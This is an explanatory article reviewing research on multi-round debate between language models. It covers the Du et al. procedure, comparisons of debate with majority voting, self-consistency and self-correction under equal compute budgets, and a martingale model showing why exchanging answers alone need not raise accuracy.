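# Does Multi-Round Debate Between Language Models Improve Answers or Only Make Them More Persuasive?

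## What is a multi-round debate between language models?

In a multi-round debate, several language models answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. A language model is a program that takes in a text, called the prompt, and writes a continuation of it. An agent is one running instance of a language model, with its own prompt and message history. The agents in a debate can run on the same model or on different ones. In each round, every agent answers once. Researchers have used debates to answer more arithmetic and exam questions correctly, to help people check answers they could not have worked out themselves, and to develop positions on political questions that have no agreed answer.

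It is hard to establish whether debate improves answers. When an agent reads its peers' replies, their reasons could change its next answer, but so could their confident tone, their length, or the number of peers that agree.

### One sum, three agents, two rounds

Much of the later work builds on a procedure from Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. They usually used three agents and two rounds. One of their example questions was the sum 4 + 23×6 + 24 − 24×12, which equals −122. Their transcript for it shows two agents, called A and B below. Agent C is invented to bring the number to the usual three.

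In the first round, each agent gets only the question and an instruction to state its answer at the end. Agent A replies −244 and shows no working. Agent B does the multiplications first, gets 138 and 288, and arrives at −122. Agent C uses the same method but miscalculates 23×6 as 128 and arrives at −132.

A script then sends each agent a new message with the full text of the other two agents' replies, a request to "use these opinions carefully as additional advice", and a request for an updated answer. Agent A, for example, receives the replies of B and C. Each agent's own first reply stays in its history.

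| Agent | First answer | Pasted in before round 2 | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −244 | replies of B and C | −122 |
| B | −122 | replies of A and C | −122 |
| C (invented) | −132 | replies of A and B | −132 |

In the printed transcript, A now works through the sum in the correct order and changes its answer to −122, while B keeps its answer of −122. Suppose that C repeats its mistake. The script extracts the final number from each reply and selects the most common one, so the group's answer is −122 by two votes to one. A vote after the first round would have had no winner because all three answers were different.

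Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate*, write the rule down in general form. Call the question x, and let Z(t−1) be the list of all the agents' replies in the previous round. Agent i then produces its next reply z with probability P(z | x, Z(t−1), φ), where φ stands for what is particular to that agent's model, such as its architecture and training data. The debate stops after a fixed number of rounds or as soon as the extracted answers agree. In this version every agent sees the same list, its own last reply included, so two agents can differ only through chance in how they generate text and through differences between their models. (Estornell and Liu count the first answers as round 0. Du and colleagues start at 1.)

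Without a debate, a majority vote can still pick the most common answer among agents that have never communicated, or among several replies from one model to the same question. The second method is called self-consistency. It works only if the model's output varies a little between attempts, and it assumes that correct attempts agree with each other more often than faulty ones do. Tian, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking*, compare self-consistency with debate. Both methods draw several replies to one question and vote, but self-consistency uses independent replies, while debate uses replies that the agents wrote after reading each other's. Self-consistency is therefore a natural baseline for debate, since three agents over two rounds produce six replies, and one could instead generate six independent ones.

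Agent A corrected its wrong answer after its peers replied. Du and colleagues also print a case in which an agent abandons a correct answer. Courtney reports that 48 people attended a concert, which overstates the true number by 20%, and the agents must work out how many came. One agent solves 1.2 × x = 48 and gets 40, which is right. The other takes 20% off 48 and gets 38.4. In the second round, the first agent writes that its peer's answer is incorrect and proposes returning to the first solution's method, but then computes 48 × 0.8 = 38.4. By the third round, both agents have settled on 38, explaining that a concert cannot have a fraction of a person in it, and neither took the fraction as a sign that the calculation was wrong.

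In both printed transcripts, the two agents fully agree by the end, so agreement alone is not a sign that a debate went well.

### Peer debate, judged debate and open discussion

The method Du and colleagues devised is a peer debate, in which agents work toward a better joint answer. No agent is assigned a side or declared the winner, and agents can change their answers without penalty.

Judged debate is older and had a different purpose. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way for people to train a system whose answers they cannot check. Two agents see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The debate is a zero-sum game, meaning that one agent's gain is the other's loss, and training pushes each agent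 to win as often as possible. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say explicitly that only experiments can show where it holds.

Their example of counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge might settle a question it could not answer alone. Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one of the halves must be false too, and Bob names that half. Alice splits that half in the same way, Bob names the false part, and they continue until a single number remains. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime. Alice's best strategy is to give the true total at the start.

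This is why *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) classifies debate as a form of scalable oversight, which seeks ways for a less capable evaluator to supervise a more capable model. The debate is supposed to inform the judge, and the debaters are not supposed to learn from each other. In another example from Irving and colleagues, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. If Alice then switches to Hawaii, she loses, because Bob's suggestion of Bali was enough to counter Alaska. In a peer debate, the same switch could be what the designers wanted.

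In an open discussion, agents with different personas talk without voting or picking a winner. A persona is an identity written into an agent's prompt, with a worldview, a list of priorities and a manner of speaking. In *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains*, Bailey (2025) built a system called Dialectica, in which seven such agents, including a macroeconomist, an environmental scientist and an indigenous rights advocate, discussed nine topics in the governance of carbon markets for five rounds each. The prompts instructed each agent only to stay true to its worldview and set no goal such as persuading the others or finding consensus. Bailey wanted the agents to form better-developed views, which could then help people think about problems that have no checkable solution.

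*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) describes a related system for defeasible domains, where a new argument can overturn a reasonable conclusion. Its opening instructions place intellectual honesty above winning the debate and present each persona as a lens for analysis, with no fixed conclusions to defend. These instructions show what the designers want, but the agents may not follow them.

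### What an agent remembers of a debate

A debate does not train a model, so the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, stay the same throughout. An earlier exchange can affect a later reply only if the current prompt includes text from that exchange or about it.

The simplest text of this sort is the transcript of the debate so far. Tian and colleagues therefore call the previous round's replies "memories". In their variant, the agents evaluate those replies and mask the ones that look wrong before answering again. Without such a filter, faulty replies enter the next prompt in the same way as sound ones.

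Agents can use stored notes from one debate in another. In *Remember and Reweight* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026), each agent saves a record of every round once a debate is over. The record holds the question, a summary of the discussion, the share of agents behind the most popular answer, everybody's replies, the correct answer, and whether the agent's own reply was right. When a similar situation comes up in a later debate, the system retrieves the closest records and adds them to the prompt. The search also takes account of how far the agents already agree. It favours records of debates that ended well when the agents are divided, and lets in more varied records when most of them agree, because a majority may share one mistake. All of this requires some signal of whether a past debate reached a good answer. Jin and colleagues get that signal from the answer key to their exam questions,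 but an open question, such as one about carbon markets, has no answer key.

An agent with self-editing memory rewrites notes or instructions that are then added to its later prompts. Dialectica uses an elaborate version, in which the software rebuilds an agent's prompt on every turn from its persona, a rule to rely only on evidence, notes found by searching its memory, and any documents or web results. After each round, the agent writes a reflection on what worked, what failed and what to adjust. Once it has enough experience (by default, three debates and two topics with merged notes), it may propose changes to its persona, but the software applies only changes to permitted fields. These can include priorities, preferred types of evidence, debating style and communication style, but not areas of expertise.

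After forty-five rounds, an agent that has edited its own instructions might argue from better evidence, or it might have learned a more persuasive style.

### What counts as a better answer

When questions have an answer key, quality means accuracy, the share of questions on which the extracted answer matches the key. A fluent wrong answer scores zero, so presentation cannot affect the score. It can still affect the debate, because the agents read each other's full replies and may follow the one that sounds more confident. Accuracy also doesn't measure reasoning, so an agent that copies the right number from a peer scores the same as one that found and fixed its own error.

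When there is no answer key, researchers usually rely on a judge's preferences instead. The judge, who can be a person or another model, reads two answers to the same question and picks one. Many such choices can be combined into a ranking, using a method such as Elo, the chess rating system in which beating a strong opponent counts for more than beating a weak one. Bailey paired only agents with the same persona, such as two economists, so that a judge's preference for one role could not decide the outcome.

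A judge may prefer one answer to another because its content is better or because its presentation is better. An answer has better content if it makes truer claims, includes more relevant evidence, or meets an objection that the other answer ignores. Presentation covers whatever can vary while the claims stay the same, such as length, confidence, tone and structure. For example, two answers might both warn that rapid approval of forest projects endangers local land rights, one in a single hesitant sentence and the other under a heading, in numbered steps, with no hint of doubt. Both make the same argument, so a judge who prefers the second is responding to its presentation.

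Bailey warns that debates with a winner and a judge invite "rhetorical optimization" and suffer from the judge's biases, so the Dialectica agents are not told to win. This removes one incentive for rhetoric during the discussion, but a judge still compares the agents' answers afterwards. An agent that keeps notes on which of its strategies worked could also pick up a persuasive style without being asked to.

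### Why a changed answer proves little by itself

Debate is supposed to work by argument, so the change to look for is genuine revision. An agent genuinely revises when it changes its answer, or its support for an answer, because of the content of an argument, and the change remains when someone asks it again in neutral terms. A genuine revision can still be wrong, as when an agent follows a plausible but false argument to a wrong answer. Prompt-induced drift is a change without a new reason, caused by a repeated question, an instruction about tone or persona, or just the length of the conversation.

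Agent A's move from −244 to −122 fits either description. B's worked calculation may have exposed the error, or just seeing other numbers may have been enough to change A's answer. The request for an updated answer may also have led A to write out the multiplications it had skipped the first time, in which case its peers contributed nothing. The transcript would look much the same in all three cases.

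A's own account does not settle the matter either. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, treats the agreement an agent reports, the agreement its text expresses and the change in its own answer as separate measurements, none of which establishes what the model believes or how it reached its answer. In the concert problem, the agent called its peer's answer incorrect and then adopted it in the same reply, which shows why these measurements should be kept separate.

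The basic remedy is a no-peer control, which asks an agent to reconsider its answer without showing it anything from the other agents. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) take an agent's first answer and send three separate prompts. One contains only the question and that answer, another adds the peers' answers, and the third also adds their reasoning. All three end with the same request to reconsider, and none mentions a majority or the peers' reliability. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) uses a similar control, a "second look" without peers, for models that act as judges.

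Peer adoption occurs when an agent changes its answer to one that a peer gave. It is beneficial if a wrong answer becomes right, harmful if a right answer becomes wrong, and neither if one wrong answer replaces another. Conformity is the narrower case in which an agent keeps its answer under the no-peer control but adopts a peer's answer after seeing the others' responses. If A reaches −122 on its own second attempt, the correction can't be credited to the debate. If A keeps −244 when working alone but switches to −122 after seeing only its peers' numerical answers, that is beneficial conformity. If A switches only after seeing the written-out calculation, the argument is a plausible cause.

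This comparison can only make the explanation plausible, because adding reasoning to a prompt also makes it longer. Qian controls for length in a separate test that replaces a peer's argument with neutral filler of the same length and leaves the rest of the input unchanged. A model can also answer the same prompt differently by chance, so researchers can learn little from a control about any single switch and have to compare rates over many questions.

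## Does debate produce more correct answers than the same computation without it?

In a debate, agents generate several replies to one question and read one another's replies. If debate produces correct answers more often than a single reply does, the extra computation alone could explain the improvement. Models usually score higher when they get several attempts at a question, even if the attempts share no information. A fair test therefore compares debate with a method that uses about the same computation but doesn't let agents see one another's replies.

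Researchers measure computation by the number of replies, the number of tokens (words or parts of words) a model writes, the total number it reads and writes, or the running time. Two methods can be equal on one measure and differ greatly on another.

### The first results, on GPT-3.5

Du and colleagues ran their main experiments on gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, an early ChatGPT model. They compared debate with a single agent's reply, a majority vote and reflection, in which one agent criticises and revises its own answer. On arithmetic like the sum in the previous section, the single agent got 67.0% right, the vote 69.0%, reflection 72.1% and debate 81.8%. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the single agent got 77.0% right, the vote 81.0%, reflection 75.0% and debate 85.0%. Debate also produced better chess moves, as rated by a chess engine.

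On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, debate raised accuracy from 63.9% to 71.1%, while reflection lowered it to 57.7%. Du and colleagues left majority voting, the most obvious alternative to debate, out of their factual tests, including MMLU, because free-text answers, such as the biographies they also asked for, are hard to compare. That reason doesn't apply to MMLU, where every answer is a letter.

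All the methods used the same model and starting prompt, but not the same amount of computation. The vote apparently counted one reply from each of three agents, half as many as the debate produced, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that debate takes more computation. The samples were also small. On GSM8K, debate beat the vote by four problems in a hundred, with margins of error of 3.5 and 3.9 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for debate's lead of almost 13 points in arithmetic, although a vote over six replies might have narrowed it.

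Two of the study's results favour debate more than its averages do. In some cases every agent began with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, which a vote over the first answers could not have done. Accuracy in arithmetic also rose with each added round up to the fourth, then levelled off. Prompts that made agents more stubborn slowed agreement and led to better final answers.

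### Taking the vote before the discussion

Later comparisons were less favourable. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. In one, debate did not reliably beat self-consistency and was more sensitive to its settings. In another, a single agent with a strong prompt came close to the best discussion method. In a third, debate and self-consistency were allowed the same number of replies, and debate again did no better.

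*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separates the effect of having several agents from the effect of their discussion. Five agents answer independently, and a vote over their answers measures the first effect. The agents then debate for two, three or five more rounds and vote again, and any difference between the two votes is due to the discussion. Two rounds of debate bring the total to fifteen replies, three times as many as the first vote used.

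On average, debate did not beat a vote taken before it began. Over seven test sets, five copies of Qwen2.5-7B scored 76.9% with the early vote and 73.8% after two rounds in which every agent read all the others' answers. For Llama3.1-8B, the scores were 72.4% and 69.3%. (The "7B" and "8B" give a model's size in billions of weights.) A single reply scored lower than debate for both models, at 72.1% and 62.0%, so debate looks successful when a single reply is the only baseline.

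The average for Qwen depends heavily on one test, arithmetic, where the early vote was right 99% of the time and the debate 76%. Without arithmetic, the two are tied, with means over the other six tests of 73.2% for the vote and 73.4% for the debate. For Llama, the vote still leads by about 2.5 points. Ten extra replies per question made no measurable improvement on most tests and made answers much less accurate on one, which doesn't show that debate is generally harmful. Du and colleagues had found their clearest gain on the same kind of task, using another model and three agents, and neither result can be generalized to all arithmetic.

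The results were similar with a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. On GSM8K, the early vote scored 94.3% and the two-round debate scored 94.0%. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage, the early vote scored 86.7% and the debate scored 86.3%.

More rounds did not help either. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 71.1% after three and 70.5% after five, and Llama3.1-8B's fell from 69.3% to 67.9% and 67.6%. Choi and colleagues and Pavlíček and colleagues both cite other work in which additional rounds lowered accuracy. Du and colleagues saw improvement up to four rounds, but on a single task with a single model. Choi and colleagues also prove that, for idealised agents, debate leaves the expected belief in the right answer unchanged, which would explain accuracy staying flat but not falling.

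They then tried to fix the procedure. In one variant, an agent whose answer matches the majority keeps it in the next round. In another, each agent adopts the majority answer with a probability of 30% and otherwise generates a new answer. With two rounds, both variants raised Qwen2.5-7B to about 76%, slightly below the early vote. A third variant froze every correct answer once an agent produced it and reached about 83% after five rounds. This variant can't be used in practice because it needs the answer key, but it shows that the agents produced many correct answers that the ordinary procedure then lost.

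### Debate, noise and isolated self-correction

A vote taken before any discussion shows what a team could do without debate. But debate also gives agents a chance to revise their answers, and revision alone might improve them. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) therefore let all their teams revise and varied only what the agents read before revising.

Each team consisted of ten copies of one model, either Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B, and worked for three rounds. One test was GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in school word problems with larger and more unusual ones. The other was MMLU-Hard, a set of exam questions in college physics, college mathematics, formal logic, econometrics and accounting. Qwen answered 1,017 problems on GSM-Hard, and every other combination of model and test covered 100 questions. Each combination had three runs.

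After the same first round, the teams went on under one of three conditions:

- In the debate condition, each agent read the answers of its nine peers, the confidence they stated and up to 140 tokens of their reasoning, with the most confident peer first.
- In the noise condition, each agent read peers' reasoning about unrelated problems.
- In the self-correction condition, each agent saw only its own previous answer.

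Every team voted at the end, so "self-correction" here means ten agents that revise separately and then vote. The table shows percent accuracy after the third round and the total tokens read and written per question.

| Test | Model | One reply | Debate | Noise | Self-correction | Tokens, debate | Tokens, self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 | 18,240 | 5,396 |
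| GSM-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| GSM-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 | 17,401 | 6,170 |
| MMLU-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 28,631 | 12,831 |
| MMLU-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 | 18,723 | 7,009 |

Debate more than doubled Qwen's score on GSM-Hard compared with a single reply. The gain didn't depend on peers, because the agents improved at least as much without them in the self-correction control. Voting alone can't explain the gain either. In the first round, at least one of the ten agents had the right answer on only 39.7% of the problems, so no vote at that stage could have scored higher. Most of the improvement came from trying again. The first prompt had asked for a solution in at most four lines, which may have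 left more errors than usual to correct.

The noise control, in which agents read reasoning about a different problem, separates the effect of the peers' replies from the effect of having more text to read. On GSM-Hard, Ministral scored 48.3% with self-correction, 31.3% with noise and 20.7% with debate. Irrelevant reasoning alone lowered accuracy by 17.0 of the 27.6 points between self-correction and debate, so this model coped badly with a longer prompt regardless of its content. Reading peers' reasoning about the actual problem lowered accuracy by another 10.6 points. The control is imperfect because sound reasoning about a different problem can still show an agent how to lay out its own. Bertalanič and Fortuna offer this as a possible explanation for why noise beat debate for Qwen.

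On GSM-Hard, individual agents were slightly more accurate after debate than after self-correction, but the final vote helped debating teams less. Qwen agents were right 56.1% of the time after debate and 54.0% after self-correction, and for Llama the figures were 36.9% and 32.2%. The vote added 2.7 points for debating Qwen teams and 7.0 for self-correcting ones, and for Llama it added 2.4 and 8.8. Debating agents agree with each other more, so they make the same mistakes more often, and voting can only cancel mistakes when they differ between agents.

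#### How firm the differences are

Bertalanič and Fortuna used McNemar's test to compare debate with the best control for each model and benchmark. The test uses only the questions that one method gets right and the other gets wrong, and checks whether they favour one method by more than chance would explain. They report p-values below 0.001 for Qwen on both benchmarks and for Ministral on GSM-Hard, and 0.002 for Ministral on MMLU-Hard. Llama's differences were not significant (p = 0.155 and 0.131).

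These p-values call for some caution because the counts pool three runs over the same questions, and repeated attempts at one question are not independent evidence. Some of the p-values also don't fit the published counts. For Llama on GSM-Hard, self-correction solved about 20 cases that debate missed, and debate solved about 15 that self-correction missed, which gives a p-value near 0.5. For Ministral on MMLU-Hard, a lead of ten correct answers in 300 can't produce a p-value below 0.004.

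Ministral clearly did worse with debate on GSM-Hard. Its debating teams scored 18%, 21% and 23% in the three runs, while its self-correcting teams scored 44%, 55% and 46%. Qwen's six-point deficit on MMLU-Hard is less certain, because debate scored 63%, 65% and 54%, and much of the deficit comes from that last run. When Bertalanič and Fortuna raised the temperature, which controls how much a model's output varies, Qwen's self-correction score fell from 66.7% to 60.0%. Debate scored 61.7%, and the difference between the two methods is well within chance.

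The length limit on replies mattered even more in one case. With a limit of 350 tokens on MMLU-Hard, 82.2% of the debating Ministral agents ran out of space before stating an answer in the third round, and the team trailed self-correction by 26.3 points. With 1,024 tokens, the limit used in the table, the gap shrank to 3.3 points.

Showing each agent fewer peers' responses saved tokens but did not make debate competitive. Qwen agents that read two peers' responses scored 59.7% on GSM-Hard and 60.7% on MMLU-Hard, about the same as those that read nine. In a preliminary run with Qwen2.5-32B on 100 GSM-Hard problems, debate scored 58.6%, noise 59.0% and self-correction 63.0%.

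#### What the extra tokens bought

Debate used between 2.2 and 3.4 times as many tokens as self-correction. For Qwen on GSM-Hard, nearly all the extra tokens were ones the agents read. The debating agents wrote 2,428 tokens per problem and read 15,812, while the self-correcting agents wrote 2,336 and read 3,060. The comparison was therefore close to equal in tokens written, but debate used far more in total. Debate still did worse, so a lack of computation can't explain the result.

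Bertalanič and Fortuna also gave one agent ten times the usual space for its reply and told it to check its work. On MMLU-Hard it beat the debating team for all three models, and Qwen used only 619 tokens per question. On GSM-Hard the single agent scored slightly higher than debate with Llama (40.0% against 39.3%), slightly lower with Ministral (18.7% against 20.7%), and much lower with Qwen (43.5% against 58.8%). One long reply could therefore replace debate on the exam questions with little computation, but repeated revision and voting did much better on Qwen's arithmetic.

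### Equal budgets

Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, limited every method to 960 output tokens per question. A single reply could use all 960, while a vote among three replies allowed 320 for each. The debate split the tokens across seven turns. Two agents each gave an answer, a rebuttal and a closing statement, and a moderator then gave the verdict. Each agent had 192 tokens for its first answer.

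On 300 questions from MuSiQue, which require a model to combine several facts, Llama 3.1 8B scored 39.7% with one reply, 40.3% with the vote and 43.7% with debate. Ministral 3 8B scored 48.3%, 49.0% and 47.0%, in the same order. On 150 GSM8K problems, Llama scored 81.3%, 83.3% and 60.7%, and Ministral scored 90.7%, 74.7% and 79.3%. Debate scored highest in only one of the four comparisons. Hu and colleagues attribute Ministral's oddly low vote score on GSM8K to an unsuitable temperature setting, so debate's lead over the vote there is weak evidence for debate.

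Although the token limit was equal, votes on MuSiQue typically took between 26 and 117 tokens and debates between 422 and 518, so Llama's gain of 3.4 points came with several times as much writing. The limit can also hurt debate, because an agent that has 192 tokens for its first solution may have to cut short a calculation that a single reply could finish. This could partly explain Llama's drop on GSM8K, though Hu and colleagues do not test it.

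Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave a single agent and a debate the same limit on tokens used for reasoning before answering. Prompts and final answers were excluded, so reading a peer's reply did not count toward the limit. In the debate, two agents shared the limit, answered, criticised each other's answers and passed everything to another agent, which decided on the final answer. The models were Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and each question again required several facts.

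With only 100 reasoning tokens, debate averaged 37.0% and the single agent 29.0%. Tran and Kiela discount this result because neither method produces useful reasoning at that length. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% and debate 38.0%. DeepSeek's score dropped the most with debate, from 38.3% to 32.0% on MuSiQue. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose with debate, from 39.1% to 43.5% on MuSiQue and from 60.0% to 66.0% on a second set called FRAMES. Tran and Kiela report that across all budgets above 100 tokens, the single agent was either the best system or statistically indistinguishable from the best.

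The Gemini results are the hardest to interpret. The visible reasoning in a single Gemini call levels off well below the limit, while a design that makes several calls produces more reasoning under the same nominal limit. Debate's lead with Gemini 2.5 Pro may therefore come from a greater amount of reasoning, which the experiment was meant to hold constant.

One equal-budget comparison slightly favors debate. Pavlíček and colleagues describe a workshop study that used running time to estimate computation. With the model fixed, debate scored 1.3 points higher than self-consistency, a difference within the study's uncertainty. Choosing a larger model made more difference. Every arrangement of an 8B model, with or without debate, scored below a single step-by-step reply from the 70B model of the same family.

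A larger model is not always a better use of computation, however. In Pavlíček and colleagues' own experiment, models judged 300 factual claims from supplied evidence, with their reasoning mode switched off. Qwen 3.5 9B was right on 186 claims and the 27B version on only 156, because the larger model declined to decide far more often. Taking a vote over five readings by the 9B model raised its score to 196. A procedure with separate roles for proposing evidence, challenging it and auditing it used about as much computation as the vote and got 164 right. This was not a peer debate, since the roles don't revise their answers after reading one another, but it does show repetition beating an elaborate division of labour at similar computation. Even when the role procedure overruled the single judge only where it reached a verdict, and the judge's answer stood elsewhere, the combination got 195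 right, one fewer than the vote.

### Where debate has helped

Hu and colleagues provide the best evidence on how varied first answers affect debate, because they sorted the MuSiQue questions by how far the three voting replies agreed. On the 74 questions where all three replies differed, Llama's vote was right 16% of the time and its debate 35%. Debate corrected a wrong vote on 16 of these questions and replaced a correct vote with a wrong answer on 2. When the replies were unanimous, it corrected 17 wrong votes and replaced 18 correct ones, and when two of the three agreed, it corrected 14 and replaced 17. Ministral showed the same pattern more weakly, with a net gain of 5 questions when all three replies differed and net losses of 3 and 8 in the other two groups.

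There is a simple reason for part of this. A vote among three different answers is a guess, so there is little for a debate to spoil. Disagreement is a better guide to where debate is safe than to where it is needed: of the 47 questions on which Llama's debate corrected the vote, 31 fell outside the group with three different answers. (The abstract attributes this share, 66%, to unanimous votes alone, but the paper's table puts only 36% there.)

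Disagreement could still be used to decide when to debate. Hu and colleagues tested holding a debate only when all three replies differed, which happened on 25% of the questions for Llama and 31% for Ministral. This beat the best single method by 1.3 and 1.7 points. Both intervals include zero, so the gain may not be real, but the rule at least saves the computation of a debate on most questions.

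Teams of different models have a mixed record. Du and colleagues let ChatGPT and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, debate 20 GSM8K problems. Bard alone solved 11, ChatGPT alone 14, and the pair 17. The pair's lead over ChatGPT is encouraging, but it is only three problems, and the comparison has no control in which both models get a second attempt alone.

Bertalanič and Fortuna did include that control for teams with five agents from each of two models. On GSM-Hard, Llama and Ministral together scored 62.0% with debate and 50.0% with self-correction. When each model debated only copies of itself, the scores were 39.3% and 20.7%. On MMLU-Hard, the mixed team scored 48.0% with debate and 54.5% with self-correction. Qwen and Llama together scored slightly lower with debate than with self-correction on both tests, and they did worse than a team of Qwen agents alone. Mixing models therefore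 helped a great deal in one of four cases, and these were small preliminary runs. Adding a second model is useful because it makes different mistakes, but it may also increase the number of mistakes.

Assigning personas is a simpler way to vary a team, since every agent can run on the same model. Du and colleagues raised their debate score on MMLU from 71.1% to 74.2% by prompting the agents as a professor, a doctor and a mathematician. Choi and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B agents roles chosen to suit the subject. On medical exam questions, the two-round debate scored 84.2% and the early vote 82.4%, but on GSM8K the debate scored 80.3% and the vote 93.7%.

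Debate does not reliably help even where errors are easy to check, as in arithmetic, where an agent can redo a peer's calculation. Du and colleagues' results fit the idea that debate does best on such tasks, but most later results do not. Qwen2.5-7B lost 23 points in arithmetic by debating, and Llama 3.1 8B lost more than 20 on GSM8K under the token limit. Agents don't always check the errors they could check, as the concert problem in the previous section showed. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a survey which found that self-correction works when reliable feedback comes from outside the model, and the peers in these debates do not provide such feedback.

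Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, might be better at checking answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna made a first attempt to test this with Qwen3-8B-think, using 100 questions per test. On MMLU-Hard, debate scored 90%, self-correction 87%, a vote over the first answers 86% and a single agent 85%. On GSM-Hard, debate scored 72.0%, below self-correction at 73.6% and the vote over first answers at 73.0%. Debate beat self-correction by only three questions on MMLU-Hard, and it used 21,472 tokens per question, compared with about 13,200 for self-correction and 1,473 for the single agent.

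It is still the clearest sign in these experiments that a stronger model might benefit from debate, but other work suggests the opposite. Tran and Kiela cite Kim and colleagues (2025), who found that with computation held equal, the benefits of multi-agent systems shrink or reverse as the underlying model improves. Neither finding can be extended to the strongest models of 2026, because the most capable reasoning model in any of these debates was Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2025.

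## Why might exchanging answers raise accuracy, and when can it not?

Voting works because independent mistakes tend to cancel. Suppose five agents independently answer a question with two options, and each is right with probability 0.6. The probabilities that exactly three, four or five agents are right are 34.6%, 25.9% and 7.8%, so the majority is right about 68.3% of the time. With 25 such agents, it is right about 85% of the time. Voting lowers accuracy when agents are usually wrong. If each is right with probability 0.4, the majority of five is right only 31.7% of the time.

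Choi and colleagues prove that a vote among enough agents almost always picks the right answer if each agent is more likely to give it than any other single answer. With more than two options, that probability can be below one half. But their guarantee requires more than K/Δ² agents, where K is the number of options and Δ is the right answer's lead in probability over the runner-up. With four options and a lead of 0.1, that is more than 400 agents, so the guarantee doesn't cover a group of five.

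### Shared errors

Copies of one model can make the same mistakes even when they answer separately, because they have the same tendencies. Suppose that a model's replies are right with probability 0.9 on six questions out of ten, and with probability 0.15 on the other four, which touch on a common misconception. A single reply is right 60% of the time overall, as before. A vote of five replies is right on 99% of the easier questions but on less than 3% of the others, or 60.6% overall. Voting barely helps here because it makes the model's usual answer more likely to be chosen, right or wrong.

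Estornell and Liu found that when debating agents are similar, they soon stop changing their answers and settle on the answer most of them gave at the start, even if it is a common misconception. Each agent reads several versions of an error it was already inclined to make. Estornell and Liu therefore proposed removing redundant replies during the debate so that repetition would carry less weight.

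### A debate as a count of answers

To find out whether debate can do more than a vote, Choi and colleagues built a mathematical model in which an agent's belief is a list of positive numbers, one for each option. It works as follows:

1. An agent with counts of 3 for the right option and 2 for the wrong one, written (3, 2), has a belief of 3/5, or 0.6, in the right option.
2. To answer, the agent draws a pair of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random probabilities that add up to one, and then picks an option with those probabilities. On average, an agent with counts (3, 2) is right 60% of the time. So is one with counts (300, 200), but its probabilities vary much less between draws.
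3. After reading its peers' answers, the agent adds one to an option's count for every peer that chose it.

Suppose an agent with counts (3, 2) reads four peers' answers, each right with probability 0.6. On average 2.4 of the four are right, so the agent's expected new belief is (3 + 2.4)/(5 + 4) = 0.6, the same as before. The table shows the individual outcomes.

| Peers with the right answer | Probability | Agent's new belief |
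|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6% | 0.333 |
| 1 | 15.4% | 0.444 |
| 2 | 34.6% | 0.556 |
| 3 | 34.6% | 0.667 |
| 4 | 13.0% | 0.778 |

The agent's belief changes in every case, but the gains and losses cancel on average. This holds for other numbers too. If an agent has belief p and counts that add up to S, and it reads answers from n peers whose average belief is also p, its expected new belief is (pS + pn)/(S + n) = p.

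Mathematicians call a sequence a martingale if its expected next value always equals its present value. A standard example is Pólya's urn, from which someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour. An early run of red makes red more likely later, but neither colour has an advantage on average. In the same way, these agents may become confident in the right answer or the wrong one, depending on early luck. (The Martingale Score, which a later section describes, uses the idea for a different purpose.)

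The theorem is about a single agent's belief. In the same model, exchanging answers makes a vote slightly less accurate. Suppose five agents start with counts (3, 2), and each adds all five first answers, including its own, to its counts. Each agent is still right 60% of the time on average, but a vote after this round is right only 66.7% of the time, down from 68.3%, because the same lucky or unlucky set of answers has shifted all five agents in the same direction. If they went on to agree completely, a vote would be right no more often than a single agent. This fits Bertalanič and Fortuna's finding that the final vote improved accuracy less for debating agents than for agents revising alone.

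The cancellation happens only if the agents whose answers an agent reads have, on average, the same belief in the right answer as it does. This is true of identical agents that all read one another. It isn't true of agents that differ in ability, but one agent's gain can then offset another's loss. Suppose that agent A has counts (3, 2), agent B has counts (4, 1), and each adds both agents' answers to its counts. A's expected belief rises from 0.6 to 0.629 and B's falls from 0.8 to 0.771, so their average stays at 0.7. Choi and colleagues prove that this average stays constant in any group where everyone reads everyone and the agents' counts have equal totals.

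### Does the model fit real debates?

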